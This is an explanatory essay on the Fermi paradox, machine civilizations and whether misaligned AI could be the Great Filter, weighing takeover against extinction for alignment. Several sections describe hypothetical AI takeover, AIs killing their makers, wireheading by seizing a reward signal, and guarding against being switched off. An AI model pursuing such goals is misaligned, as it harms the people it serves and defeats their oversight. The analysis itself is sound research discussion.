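Ćirković and Bradbury predict that computing civilizations will move toward the edge of the galaxy until matter becomes too scarce. Starlight slightly warms solid objects even between the stars, and there is less of it farther out. The outer galaxy also has fewer supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and more of its hydrogen is still available as fuel. Ćirković and Bradbury expect these civilizations to be compact, more like city-states than empires, and therefore hard to see.

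But the temperature advantage is small. On their figures, starlight in the Sun's part of the galaxy has an energy density of 7 × 10<sup>-13</sup> ergs per cubic centimeter, compared with 4 × 10<sup>-13</sup> for the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. A black object with no power source would settle at about 3.5 kelvin in this region and 2.7 kelvin far outside the galaxy. Moving out there would therefore allow at most 29% more computing per joule.

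A working computer also heats itself. At 50 kelvin, it would give off about 40,000 times as much heat as it absorbed from its surroundings near the Sun, so moving somewhere colder would hardly help. Safety and hydrogen look like better reasons to move. But by the formula that Ćirković and Bradbury use for the galaxy's disk, only about 4% of the disk's starlight comes from more than 49,000 light-years from the center, where they expect supernovae and similar hazards to be very rare. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible, rather than as efficiently as possible, would therefore have good reason to stay where most of the stars are.

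Ćirković and Bradbury predict that conventional radio searches will keep finding nothing. No search has confirmed a signal since, but we would expect the same result if nobody were there or if the transmitters were weak. An essay published by Caltech estimates that even the best searches would miss a transmitter broadcasting across the galaxy in all directions unless it used about 10,000 times as much power as all of humanity.

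Even if most civilizations are machines, the first signal we detect might not come from one, although Shostak has bet dozens of astronomers a coffee that it will. Dick thinks machines would be more interested in receiving our messages than in sending any to us. If each machine civilization is ten million times less likely to be noticed than a biological one, the first signal is more likely to come from a biological civilization even if mach civilizations outnumber them a million to one.

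### Easier travel and unfamiliar goals

The hypothesis makes the Fermi observation harder to explain for two reasons. Machines can stay dormant through a voyage of 10,000 years, and Ivliev notes that their makers can accept losing most of them on the way. Machines may also greatly increase the number of civilizations that exist at once. If one civilization appears in the galaxy every 10 million years and lasts for 10,000, the average number is 0.001, so there are usually none. If each has machine successors that last a billion years, the average is 100. Rees draws the same conclusion from the Drake equation, that there may be more civilizations than we thought and that most of them are artificial.

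But intelligent machines may have no drive to expand. Ćirković and Bradbury argue that territoriality and the drive to expand come from biological evolution and lose their relevance once evolution is no longer biological. Ivliev describes a 2026 article in which the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argues that civilizations will leave their largest decisions to AI, which may see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. Machines might also turn inward or hide, in which case a galaxy full of them could look empty.

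Machines probably wouldn't escape evolution so completely. If some copy themselves and others don't, the copiers will eventually outnumber the rest, whatever their designers intended. Schneider thinks early superintelligent machines might keep their makers' goals of survival and reproduction. Ivliev adds that a rational machine with no interest in conquest could still send out copies to guard against disaster. Hart's requirement that an explanation cover every civilization at every stage applies to machines too, and a long-lived machine has more time to change its mind than a short-lived species.

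### What could count as evidence

Nobody has found an artificial mind from elsewhere, so the hypothesis depends on reasoning about the four premises. The clearest confirmation would be a probe in the solar system, working or dead, because we could take it apart. Ćirković and Bradbury suggest looking in the cold outer solar system, among the Kuiper belt objects and comets beyond Neptune.

Most signs of technology seen from a distance wouldn't reveal who built it. Biological engineers and machines could both surround a star with collectors, and the waste heat might look the same. Location would be a better clue. A signal from beside a short-lived hot star, where life could not have had time to evolve, would suggest machines or at least travelers. Large structures at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies would suggest the same, and Ćirković and Bradbury propose them as the real test of their idea.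 Rees expects that we might pick up only a by-product or malfunction of some very complex machine, with no message to decode. Astronomers would then have to rule out every natural explanation, as they are still trying to do for the remaining Hephaistos candidates.

Schneider doubts that we would recognize a superintelligence's technology, and mentions the astrophysicist Caleb Scharf's speculation that it might be part of dark matter. If its traces are indistinguishable from nature, no observation could be evidence for or against its existence.

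The first evidence will probably come from our own future. If AI overtakes humanity within the next century or two, we will have one complete example of the short interval. If people still have computers and are still in charge a thousand years from now, Dick's timetable will have failed in the only case anyone can check. Neither outcome would show how long machine civilizations last, which matters most to whether they are the majority.

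## Whether advanced civilizations would stay quiet

If machine civilizations are common and last for billions of years, something must be keeping them out of sight. They might be dormant, hiding, occupied with their own computing, or under orders to leave us alone. The reason has to hold for every one of them to meet Hart's requirement.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* notes that any mechanism that keeps civilizations quiet must be extremely reliable, and that even if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, this would do little to resolve the paradox. If N civilizations each stay quiet with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that all of them do is p<sup>N</sup>. With 1,000 civilizations and a p of 99%, that is about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance that all 1,000 stay quiet, p would have to be 99.93%. If each civilization contains ten factions that could launch a probe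 on their own, each faction would have to stay quiet with a probability of 99.993%.

This calculation assumes that nobody can stop anybody else. If a single power could stop all the others, its one decision would replace thousands. A proposal can therefore pass the test by identifying either a motive that everyone shares or a means of enforcement.

### Sleeping until the universe cools

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that old civilizations have claimed their territory and are lying dormant until the universe is colder, when computing will take far less energy. They called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

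The idea rests on Landauer's limit, which is also behind Ćirković and Bradbury's formula for the number of bits a computer can process per joule. A memory bit that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it leaves only one, which lowers its entropy by k<sub>B</sub> ln 2, where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so at least that much has to appear somewhere else. Dumping an amount of heat Q into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so

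$$\frac{Q}{T} \geq k_B \ln 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q \geq k_B T \ln 2$$

Halving the temperature halves the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A computer can avoid most erasures by making every step reversible, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors.

The coldest large-scale heat sink is the cosmic background radiation, now at 2.7 kelvin. It cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of 2.67 × 10<sup>-30</sup> kelvin, set by a faint radiation that never fades in an accelerating universe. A joule saved until then could erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it could today. The mass-energy of the Earth could then power more computing than that of the whole observable universe could now.

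The full gain is probably out of reach. Below about 10<sup>-8</sup> kelvin, quantum effects limit a computer's reliability more than heat does, and Sandberg and colleagues treat this as a more realistic working temperature. Waiting some 270 billion years to reach it would still bring a gain of about 300 million times, which is a strong reason to wait.

But Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, showed that there is nothing to wait for. Landauer's limit gives the price of dumping entropy into the background radiation, and a civilization can dump it elsewhere. Take a hot rock and a cold one. Heat that flows between them can drive an engine, the engine can power the erasing, and the entropy ends up in the cold rock. This works until both rocks are equally warm, and the number of bits erased is at most

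$$\frac{S_{max} - S}{k_B \ln 2}$$

where S is the rocks' total entropy at the start and S<sub>max</sub> is the most they can hold at the same total energy. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in this formula, so the rocks can erase as many bits today as in a trillion years.

Waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference of this kind. Even then, it could trap some background radiation in a container and use that as the cold rock, but doing so would take more matter. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling sky is an extra reason to expand. They caution that their model of the background radiation is crude, but the argument about the rocks doesn't involve that radiation.

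Astronomers could already rule out some dormant civilizations. A civilization that wanted to save dark matter would steer its galaxies out of collisions, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that one such maneuver would shine as brightly as 500 trillion Suns. Dormant civilizations that cared only about ordinary matter would be harder to notice.

### Losing interest in expansion

Civilizations might also stay quiet because expansion is a bad idea. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed in 2009 that civilizations which expand too quickly collapse, while sustainable ones expand slowly or not at all. Fast growth can't last. If a civilization used the whole output of one star and increased its energy use by 1% a year, in under 2,000 years it would need more stars than it could have reached at the speed of light.

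This sustainability solution doesn't require civilizations to agree to limit their growth, because those that grow too fast collapse. But it rules out only fast growth, and even a very slow expansion would have had time to cross the galaxy. The solution therefore explains why nobody is here only if nearly all sustainable civilizations choose not to expand at all.

John Smart's transcension hypothesis, published in 2012, is that civilizations turn inward, toward ever denser and more efficient computing, until they end up as something like a black hole. Density shortens signal delays. Light crosses a computer the size of the Earth in 0.04 seconds, but Sandberg and colleagues put the delay across a civilization the size of a galaxy supercluster at 326 million years. A civilization that mainly wants to think therefore has little use for distant colonies. But a preference for fast thinking doesn't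 guarantee that advanced civilizations "invariably leave our universe", as Smart claims in his title, because a civilization could do nearly all its computing at home and still send out a few probes.

Popov argued in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026 that a rational AI would drop expansion driven by prestige or romance. This argument has a similar gap. According to Ivliev, Popov expects AI to take over strategic decisions because civilizations become too complex for their biological members to steer. That would remove one motive for expansion from many civilizations at once but leave the others, because a rational agent pursues its goals efficiently, whatever they are.

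### Probes as insurance

Ivliev replies that even such an AI would want backups, in case a war, accident or stellar catastrophe destroyed everything in its home system. Small probes could carry the civilization's knowledge, and perhaps its genomes, to other stars. The probes could also observe planets with life up close.

He imagines launching one 10-kilogram probe a year at 1% of light speed for 10,000 years, enough to send one to every star within about 100 light-years. Each probe would need 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, or an average of 1.4 megawatts over the year, which a large wind turbine can supply.

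In Ivliev's formula, a civilization should send probes if pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that destroys everything at home, V is the value the civilization places on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the probes. Since c is tiny, almost any civilization that cares about the future should send some. But the formula leaves out the risk that a probe able to rebuild a civilization could also found a rival, which a cautious AI might fear more than a natural disaster. Ivliev expects the home world to keep the power to shut its probes down, but the order would take a century to reach a probe 100 light-years away.

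Ivliev's argument holds even if only a few civilizations are less cautious than that. He therefore thinks that no old civilization within reach of us ever got to the stage he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, when AI can run, repair and extend industry away from the home planet. His rough guess is that we are 50 to 200 years from that stage. If he is right, the filter lies somewhere before it, anywhere from the origin of life to the decades just ahead of us.

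The weak point is the evidence that no probes are here, because the small, mostly dormant probes Ivliev expects would be easy to miss. Centauri Dreams mentions the possibility of searching for them in images from the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, where AI models have already found debris from human missions.

### The dark forest

Fear could silence even civilizations that want to expand. The "dark forest" argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, holds that a civilization that detects another should destroy it at once, so the survivors are those that hide. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, reviews sixteen treatments of this decision, including a 2018 version by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis that borrows a two-player game from the Cold War. With invented payoffs, the game for one side looks like this:

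| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 10 | 0 |
| We strike | 8 | 3 |

The payoffs are the same for the other side, and peace is best for both. But if the other side strikes with probability p, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) and striking is worth 8(1 − p) + 3p, so striking is better once p exceeds 40%. In this situation, called a Hobbesian trap, each side knows that the other is making the same calculation, which makes both more nervous.

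The argument assumes that a civilization can detect another without learning its intentions, that messages travel too slowly to build trust, and that a first strike usually works and doesn't reveal who launched it. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) disputes that striking first is safe and argues from Cold War experience that the threat of retaliation could probably deter even irrationally aggressive civilizations.

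Dam adds civilizations that neither side has noticed, which might avenge the victim, attack whoever fired, or help a civilization that held back. In one example, where a neighbor is certain to attack us later, striking first gives us an expected 2.63 periods of survival out of three, compared with 1.91 if we do nothing. Without knowing what unseen civilizations would do, we can rely on that advantage only if the chance that one of them acts is at most 44.5%. With 200 periods after the first, the limit falls to 3.9%. The case for doing nothing has the same weakness, so this doesn't show that striking is a mistake, but we can't use the two-player game to predict what a frightened civilization would do.

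The dark forest has an advantage as an explanation of the Fermi observation, because hunters would destroy any civilization that didn't stay quiet, but they may do so too late. Suppose a civilization starts to expand at 10% of light speed and the nearest hunter is 1,000 light-years away. The hunter sees this after 1,000 years, and its weapon needs at least 1,000 more to arrive. By then the civilization has expanded 200 light-years in every direction, into a region that contains about 80,000 stars at Ivliev's density.

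Hunters could stop every expansion only if they already had weapons near every young civilization. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a version called the berserker hypothesis, in which a civilization sends out probes to destroy potential rivals. Those probes would have to be spread across the galaxy, so at least one civilization would have expanded. They would also have to leave planets like ours alone, even though Earth has had oxygen in its air for some 2 billion years and radio for more than a century.

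### The zoo and the first arrival

Under the zoo hypothesis, which Ball proposed in 1973, other civilizations have agreed not to contact us, perhaps to protect us or to let us develop on our own. Hart's objection to the wildlife preserve applies here, since one dissenter could end the arrangement with a single message. Hair suggested in 2011 that the first civilization in the galaxy might have had a long enough head start to set the rules for all later ones.

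*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016) tested how easily shared rules could arise. Its simulation scatters civilizations over a ring between about 20,000 and 33,000 light-years from the galaxy's center and gives each a random starting date and lifetime. A new civilization joins an older one's group if the older one's signals reached its planet before it emerged and their lifetimes overlap. Otherwise it founds a group with its own rules.

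When Forgan assumed lifetimes of about 100,000 years and starting dates spread over about a million years, more than 1,000 civilizations still formed about three groups. When he spread the dates over 100 million years, nearly every civilization was alone unless there were more than 300 of them. He concludes that a single "Galactic Club" is likely only if all civilizations last much longer than a million years and arise fairly close together. His earlier paper, *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011), adds that if the first civilization dies out, others have to pass on its rules without a break.

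Forgan also says that one ancient, long-lived civilization wouldn't be enough. That seems to result from how he assigned lifetimes, because the simulation doesn't guarantee that the first civilization is the long-lived one. Under his rule, signals can cross the ring in about 65,000 years, so a first civilization that survived would reach almost everyone who came later. If it also sent probes at 1% of light speed, it could have guards at every star after about 10 million years.

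Sandberg and colleagues rely on the same kind of enforcement. They acknowledge that aestivation would fail as an explanation if even one civilization, or one group within it, behaved differently. But aestivating civilizations would want to protect their resources, so they might leave machines running to stop younger civilizations from launching self-replicating probes. Bennett and colleagues rebut the reason for aestivating, but their argument doesn't rule out such machines, which any civilization could use.

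| Proposal | What restrains the exceptions | What we might observe |
|---|---|---|
| Aestivation | Guards, if the sleepers left any | Unusually few very massive stars, little gas escaping from galaxies, galaxy clusters heavier than cosmology predicts |
| Sustainability | Collapse, but only after fast growth | Modest energy use, or ruins of civilizations that grew too fast |
| Transcension | Nothing | Signals that fade as a civilization turns inward |
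| Popov's rational AI | Nothing | No engineering on the scale of a galaxy |
| Ivliev's quiet probes | Nothing, since it expects some to expand | Small artifacts on the Moon or asteroids, brief weak signals |
| Dark forest | Attack, if the hunters are close enough | No deliberate beacons, traces of past strikes, weapons waiting nearby |
| Zoo | Agreement, or a dominant first arrival | Contact or interference once our technology passes some limit |

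Transcension and Popov's proposal fail the test as explanations of the whole silence. Sustainability also fails unless even slow expansion is impossible. Ivliev's proposal passes because it doesn't claim that everyone stays at home, but it needs a filter to keep the number of such civilizations near zero. The other three pass only in versions where a first arrival, or a few powers that agree, can act almost everywhere.

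Those versions require at least one civilization to have expanded without visibly changing its surroundings. Guards in the Milky Way would explain why nobody has settled here, but not why Griffith and colleagues found no galaxy-wide civilization among 100,000 other galaxies. Either the same power controls those galaxies, or nobody in them has built on that scale.

We could test the enforcement hypothesis by launching self-replicating probes. A guard meant to prevent uncontrolled expansion should act before the probes have spread to many stars, so if nothing stops them, there is probably no guard.

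## Whether misaligned AI could be the Great Filter

Misaligned AI could explain an empty sky even if no civilization chose to stay quiet. For this to be the explanation, nearly every civilization would have to build such an AI and be destroyed by it, and hardly any of those AIs could go on to spread through space. Most arguments for AI as a filter are about how it might kill its makers, but whether it then spreads matters at least as much.

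### A lifetime of 200 years

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) assumes that other civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that all of them develop AI early in their technical history. It describes two ways AI could end them. Rival groups could build AI into their weapons, and its speed could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Later, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) might see its makers as a waste of energy and space and kill them with an engineered virus.

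Garrett thinks a civilization with settlements on several planets could survive such disasters, because the other planets could learn from the one that failed. That is more convincing for a war or a virus than for a superintelligence, which could follow the settlers. But he expects superintelligence within a few decades, whereas self-sufficient settlements may take centuries. If every civilization develops the two in that order, he estimates that it communicates by radio for only 100 to 200 years. He puts the three astronomical factors of the Drake equation at 0.1 and the three factors for life, intelligence and technology at another 0.1, so

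$$N = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

The galaxy would then have one or two communicating civilizations at any time, which fits the failure of radio searches to find any.

Almost any other lifetime would fit too. If civilizations lasted 10,000 years, there would be 100 of them, and searches that have covered a few parts in 10<sup>18</sup> of the possibilities would very likely have missed them all. If the biological factors are as small as many biologists think, the galaxy could be empty however long civilizations last. The figure of 100 to 200 years doesn't come from looking at the sky. It comes from two guesses about our own future, when we will build superintelligence and when we will settle other planets, which Garrett applies to everyone else. (We have had radio for about 125 years, so we have already outlived his lower figure.)

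His optimistic factors also make Hart's question harder to answer. They imply one new civilization every 100 years, or about 50 million over the 5 billion years that the galaxy has been old enough to produce them. A short average lifetime explains why few of them are transmitting now, but it doesn't explain why none ever settled the galaxy. Even if 999,999 in every million died young, about 50 would still have survived to expand.

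Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, gets similar numbers without killing anyone. He replaces the lifetime L with a detection window, the time a civilization's technology takes to go from barely detectable to unlike anything we look for. If technology improves exponentially and becomes a million times better in that time, the window is

$$\tau_d = \frac{\ln(10^6)}{\ln 2} \times \text{doubling time} \approx 20 \times \text{doubling time}$$

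A doubling time of five years gives a window of 100 years, and a doubling time of one year gives 20. Civilizations could then be common and long-lived, which Garrett presents as an alternative to self-destruction. The same equation, with the same 100 to 200 years, fits the radio silence whether civilizations die or change their technology, so the fit can't be evidence that AI kills them. In either case, the equation doesn't explain the absence of alien settlers.

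### AI as a second species

Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University had already suggested AI as the filter in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), arguing by elimination. Natural disasters seem too rare, since by one estimate they have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity. Climate change is slow enough for a civilization to respond, and humanity has so far survived nuclear weapons, which are hard to build and fairly well controlled. That leaves newer technologies that are harder to control, particularly AI.

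Bailey's elimination of other candidates goes wrong at the origin of life. He doubts that life's origin is rare because that would make the Earth special, and he thinks we should assume our planet is typical. But this overlooks the selection effect that also weakens the evidence from life's early start, so the origin of life remains a candidate. He does allow for such an effect with asteroids. A planet with observers can't have had a sterilizing impact in its recent past, so its craters understate the danger.

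Bailey's case that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on the elimination. He argues that advanced AI would be a second intelligent species on the planet, and that the Neanderthals died out when they had to share it with us. He adds two ideas from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a very intelligent AI might not have any goal we would approve of. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that AIs with very different goals would still pursue some of the same things, such as survival, resources and self-improvement, because these help with almost any goal. AI could then compete with people for resources.

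Bailey admits that there is no astronomical evidence that this has happened elsewhere. He suggests that the filter could be an AI built by the first species to develop one, which now moves through the cosmos and wipes out any biological rivals that reveal themselves. But such an AI would itself be an expanding civilization.

### The visibility objection

The visibility objection is that misaligned AI can't explain why we see no alien civilizations, because such an AI would itself spread and be seen. Katja Grace appears to have made it first, in a November 2010 post titled *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. Bostrom had included AI in his list of possible filters two years earlier. Hanson made the same point as Grace, writing in a parenthesis that the disaster ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

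*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (Gregory Lewis, 2012) develops Hanson's remark into a full argument. "UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI, an older name for misaligned AI. Lewis argues that an AI able to overpower a civilization should be at least as good at engineering as that civilization was, and that matter and energy would be useful to it for almost any goal. A misaligned AI would therefore expand into space in place of the civilization it overpowered.

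Suppose that 100 other civilizations have reached our stage, at places and times where we could see what became of them. If each had a 1% chance of producing a visible expander, whether its own people or an AI that replaced them, the chance of an empty sky is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. If each had a 10% chance, the sky would be empty only about 3 times in 100,000. The table gives the chance of an empty sky for other numbers:

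| Other civilizations whose fate we could see | 1% chance each | 10% chance each | 50% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> |

Lewis infers that two common worries are in tension. Someone who is confident that the filter is ahead of us should think that many civilizations have reached our stage but few of them produced an AI that spread. If they are instead confident that such an AI is our main danger, they should think that few civilizations have reached our stage, so most of the filter is behind us.

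In the comments under Lewis's post, one reader asked who had ever seriously argued that AI was the filter, and the person who had brought it up couldn't name anyone. Another reader then found an article by the writer George Dvorsky and an entry in Wikipedia's list of explanations for the Fermi paradox.

Garrett, who argued twelve years later that AI could be the Great Filter, concedes much of the objection. He writes that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. Since we see no galaxy-wide civilizations, he concludes that something stops them within a few centuries. AI can be the cause only if the machines die along with their makers. The nuclear war he describes could kill both, but the virus he describes would leave the superintelligence running.

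### Machines that stop when their makers do

A misaligned AI might kill its makers before it can manage without them. People still run the power stations, mines and chip factories that today's computers need, so an AI that wiped us out now would soon lose power. If this happened to a civilization around another star, we would see no sign of the civilization or its AI.

This could happen on some planets. But an AI with goals would do better to wait until machines could run the industry it depends on, so one that struck sooner would have to be careless or indifferent to its own survival. This could explain the silence only if nearly all misaligned AIs were careless or indifferent in this way. Garrett himself finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would depend on biological support. Once an AI could run industry in space, Ivliev's argument for sending out probes as insurance would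 apply to it too.

A comment under Lewis's post suggests that an industry able to make all its own parts may be too large to fit into a starship, which would be a more permanent obstacle. It would keep both machines and their makers from reaching other stars. The filter would then be the size of the industry, whether or not anyone had built a dangerous AI.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, describes a scenario in which humanity dies out from low birth rates rather than AI. The average number of births per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. In his model, if it settles at 1.35, the population falls to 10 million in 2549 and 10,000 in 3002. Machines take over more of the work as the population shrinks, and stop when the last person dies because they no longer have a use. Dougan thinks other civilizations may die out the same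 way. He also argues that machines will never become conscious, because if they did, we would see other civilizations' machines colonizing the universe.

To expand, though, a machine only needs instructions to copy itself and travel. It doesn't need to be conscious, and it won't stop merely because nobody needs it any more. If Ivliev's guess of 50 to 200 years is right, machines could run industry in space long before the last people died, and a single group could start the expansion by ordering them to keep building probes. Dougan's population forecast also makes little allowance for groups that keep having large families. If a group of 100,000 people grew by 1% a year from now on, it would have about 18 million members by 2549, more than Dougan expects in the whole world.

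His conclusion about consciousness also requires other civilizations to have existed. If we are alone, nobody has ever built machines, conscious or not, that could have colonized the universe.

### Goals that end at home

Perhaps most misaligned AIs have no use for other stars. Developers train many AI systems by giving them a reward signal, and a system that seized control of its own signal could set it to the maximum and stop pursuing anything else, which AI researchers call wireheading. Some other goals can be completed. One commenter under Lewis's post imagines an AI ordered to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It stimulates everyone's brain to produce constant pleasure, works out how to blow up the Sun, and shuts itself down because its task is complete.

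Another commenter replies that an AI that wanted to be as sure as possible of success would send out probes to check that the Sun was really gone and that nobody could bring it back, rather than shut down. Similarly, a wireheading AI that wanted its reward to stay high forever would have a reason to collect energy and guard against anything that might switch it off. An AI would stay at home only if it cared about a limited time or place and accepted being only fairly sure of success.

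Some misaligned AIs might never spread beyond their own solar system, but Bailey's orthogonality thesis makes it unlikely that nearly all of them would stay. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, misaligned AIs from many civilizations should have many different goals, some of which would require more than one solar system. The commenter who suggested wireheading conceded this, because if each civilization's AI had even a modest chance of spreading, we would see signs of it.

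### War and disease

Garrett's nuclear war scenario avoids the visibility objection, since nothing would be left to expand. But it has little to do with misalignment. AI would only worsen an existing danger, and the war would still have to destroy nearly every civilization. A war that killed 99.99% of today's 8 billion people would leave 800,000, who could have thousands of years to rebuild. Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, rejects nuclear war and global warming as filters for this reason. He allows that misaligned AI might in theory be thorough enough, but finds it hard to believe that it happens to almost every civilization.

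An engineered virus has the opposite weakness. It could kill every person on a planet and still leave the machines intact, so it would eliminate both people and machines only where the machines can't yet keep running without people.

Bailey argues that a filter would have to act too fast for a civilization to respond. A better candidate than war might therefore be a technology that nearly every civilization discovers shortly before it can build advanced AI, and that kills its discoverers before they understand it. Nobody has identified such a technology. Civilizations may also make discoveries in different orders, in which case some would already have AI that could survive without them when they discovered the dangerous technology.

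### Too fast or too well hidden

Another suggestion in the comments under Lewis's post is that AIs expand at almost the speed of light. At 99.9% of light speed, an AI that set out from 100,000 light-years away would arrive only 100 years after the light from its departure. As with fast grabby civilizations, very few observers would see it before it reached them.

Distant galaxies could therefore be full of AIs that we can't see, but this doesn't make AI the filter, because those AIs have expanded. Civilizations that kept control of their AI would be just as hard to see if they expanded at the same speed. Speed also doesn't explain why no expanding AI or civilization has reached the Earth in 4.5 billion years, so something else must make them rare.

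*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, a 2023 post, suggests that we see no aliens because an AI that we will build kills everything, everywhere and at every time. The post acknowledges that this requires faster-than-light travel, which may be impossible.

AIs might also hide from one another. A commenter on Lewis's post describes a game with 100 players in separate rooms. One is the strongest, but nobody knows which. Each must choose to expand or hide. If the strongest player expands, it wins a large prize and the others get nothing. If it hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing.

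Suppose all the other players hide. A player who expands has a 1 in 100 chance of being the strongest, so expanding is worth a hundredth of the large prize on average. Hiding guarantees the small prize. A player who cares only about the average should therefore expand if the large prize is more than 100 times the small one. It probably is, because stars burn away unused while everyone hides. An AI that wanted as much of something as possible would then expand, while a more cautious AI might still hide.

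Like any other motive for staying quiet, this caution would have to be nearly universal or enforced to explain the silence. Fear of stronger neighbors would also keep biological civilizations quiet, so the explanation doesn't require AI.

These explanations could also work together. Suppose AI-enabled wars destroy half of all civilizations, half of the survivors build AIs that strike too soon to survive, half of the remaining AIs have local goals, and half of the rest hide. One civilization in 16 would still leave a visible expander, so with 100 civilizations the chance of an empty sky would be only about 0.16%. If each explanation applied to 90% of the remaining cases instead of half, one civilization in 10,000 would leave a visible expander, and the chance of an empty sky with 100 civilizations would be 99%. But Garrett's factors imply 50 million civilizations, which would still leave about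 5,000 expanders. The combination works only if few civilizations have reached our stage, so most of the filter would have to be early anyway.

### What the silence implies about AI risk

People draw three conclusions from the silence: that AI explains it, that it is evidence AI is dangerous, and that it is evidence AI is not dangerous. The last two can be wrong even if AI played no part in causing the silence.

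Garrett argues from the short lifetimes he estimates for technological civilizations that AI needs urgent regulation. But he got those lifetimes by assuming that AI is dangerous, so they can't be evidence that it is. Our failure to find aliens would support his view only if dangerous AI made that failure more likely than the alternatives do. An AI that replaced its makers and expanded wouldn't, because it would be as visible as they would have been. If an AI ended all activity on its planet, we would be less likely to find anyone there, but the same is true of any equally thorough disaster, and a very improbable origin of life would also explain why we see no one. The case for regulating AI has to be based on what AI systems can do and how well we can control them.

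Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, argues that if a late filter and misaligned AI cannot both be real dangers, convincing evidence for both might be a reason for more optimism than convincing evidence for only one. Suppose our methods of detecting dangers are either reliable or so alarmist that they would find both dangers whatever the truth. We should believe them if they found only one, but if they found both, we would know they were alarmist and could disregard their findings.

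*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues the opposite of Garrett. Its author reasons that, unless we are unique, something must stop civilizations like ours from growing without limit. That could be self-destruction, but not an indifferent AI that consumes ever more resources, because we would see the results. He therefore finds no good reason to worry about that kind of AI, but plenty of reason to worry about the Great Filter.

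The argument depends on the condition "unless we are unique". If no other civilization has reached our stage where we could see the result, there is no earlier AI for us to see, and the sky is certain to be empty even if every civilization that builds advanced AI loses control of it, as in the top row of the table. The same is true if we are early and others have yet to appear. Lewis points out that a planet might have one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of producing intelligent life, while intelligent life has one chance in ten of developing AI safely.

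For example, if someone thinks there are equally likely to be no other civilizations or 100, and that each civilization is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% chance of leaving a visible AI, then finding the sky empty should lower their probability for the 10% figure only from 50% to 42%. It should also raise their probability that we are alone from 50% to about 85%. If they had been certain that 100 other civilizations existed, their probability for the 10% figure would have fallen to less than 1 in 10,000.

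For someone who accepts SIA, the silence is stronger evidence against an AI that spreads. In the example, SIA would make the case with 100 other civilizations 101 times as likely to begin with, and the empty sky would then leave the 10% figure with a probability below 3%. This is only partly reassuring, because by Grace's argument the same person should expect a late filter, and an empty sky is no evidence against an AI that kills its makers and then stops.

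## What an empty or occupied universe means for the stakes of AI alignment

If other civilizations are expanding, a misaligned AI that kills its makers and then expands probably does more damage than one that kills them and stops, because it takes galaxies those civilizations could have reached. If we are alone, nobody else would ever use those galaxies, so the difference hardly matters in the long run.

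### Comparing extinction with takeover

Suppose that humanity and its AI would eventually use some region of space if all went well, and call the value of that use 1. If we vanished, others would take a share d of the region, and their use of it would be worth a for every 1 that ours would have been worth. If a misaligned AI took over and expanded, its use of the region would be worth m. The long-term losses are then

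$$\text{extinction without expansion: } 1 - da \qquad\qquad \text{takeover by an expanding AI: } 1 - m$$

| Situation | d | a | m | Loss from extinction | Loss from takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We are alone | 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbors half as good as us | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Neighbors as good as us | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Neighbors who do harm | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |
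| Neighbors and AI both half as good as us | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Extinction is a smaller loss if alien neighbors would use the space for anything of value, but an AI takeover is just as bad with or without them. A takeover is worse than extinction whenever m is less than da. *What are the strategic implications if aliens and Earth* concludes that developers should build fail-safes into AI to stop it from expanding if alignment fails.

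Finnveden reached a similar formula in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*. In his simulation, if we went extinct, others would eventually take 64% of the space we would have had. If they used it as well as we would, preventing our extinction is 36% as valuable as it would be if nobody else existed. If they used it half as well, the figure is 68%, and if they did as much harm as we would do good, it is 164%. Work that makes our own future better, such as alignment, keeps its full value in every case.

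Alien civilizations would also shrink the region whose future we control. If we are alone, we or our AI will decide the fate of every galaxy we can reach, which could be billions. In Finnveden's simulation, we get about 5% of them. He doubts that this should change anyone's priorities, because estimates of the size of the far future already differ by tens of orders of magnitude.

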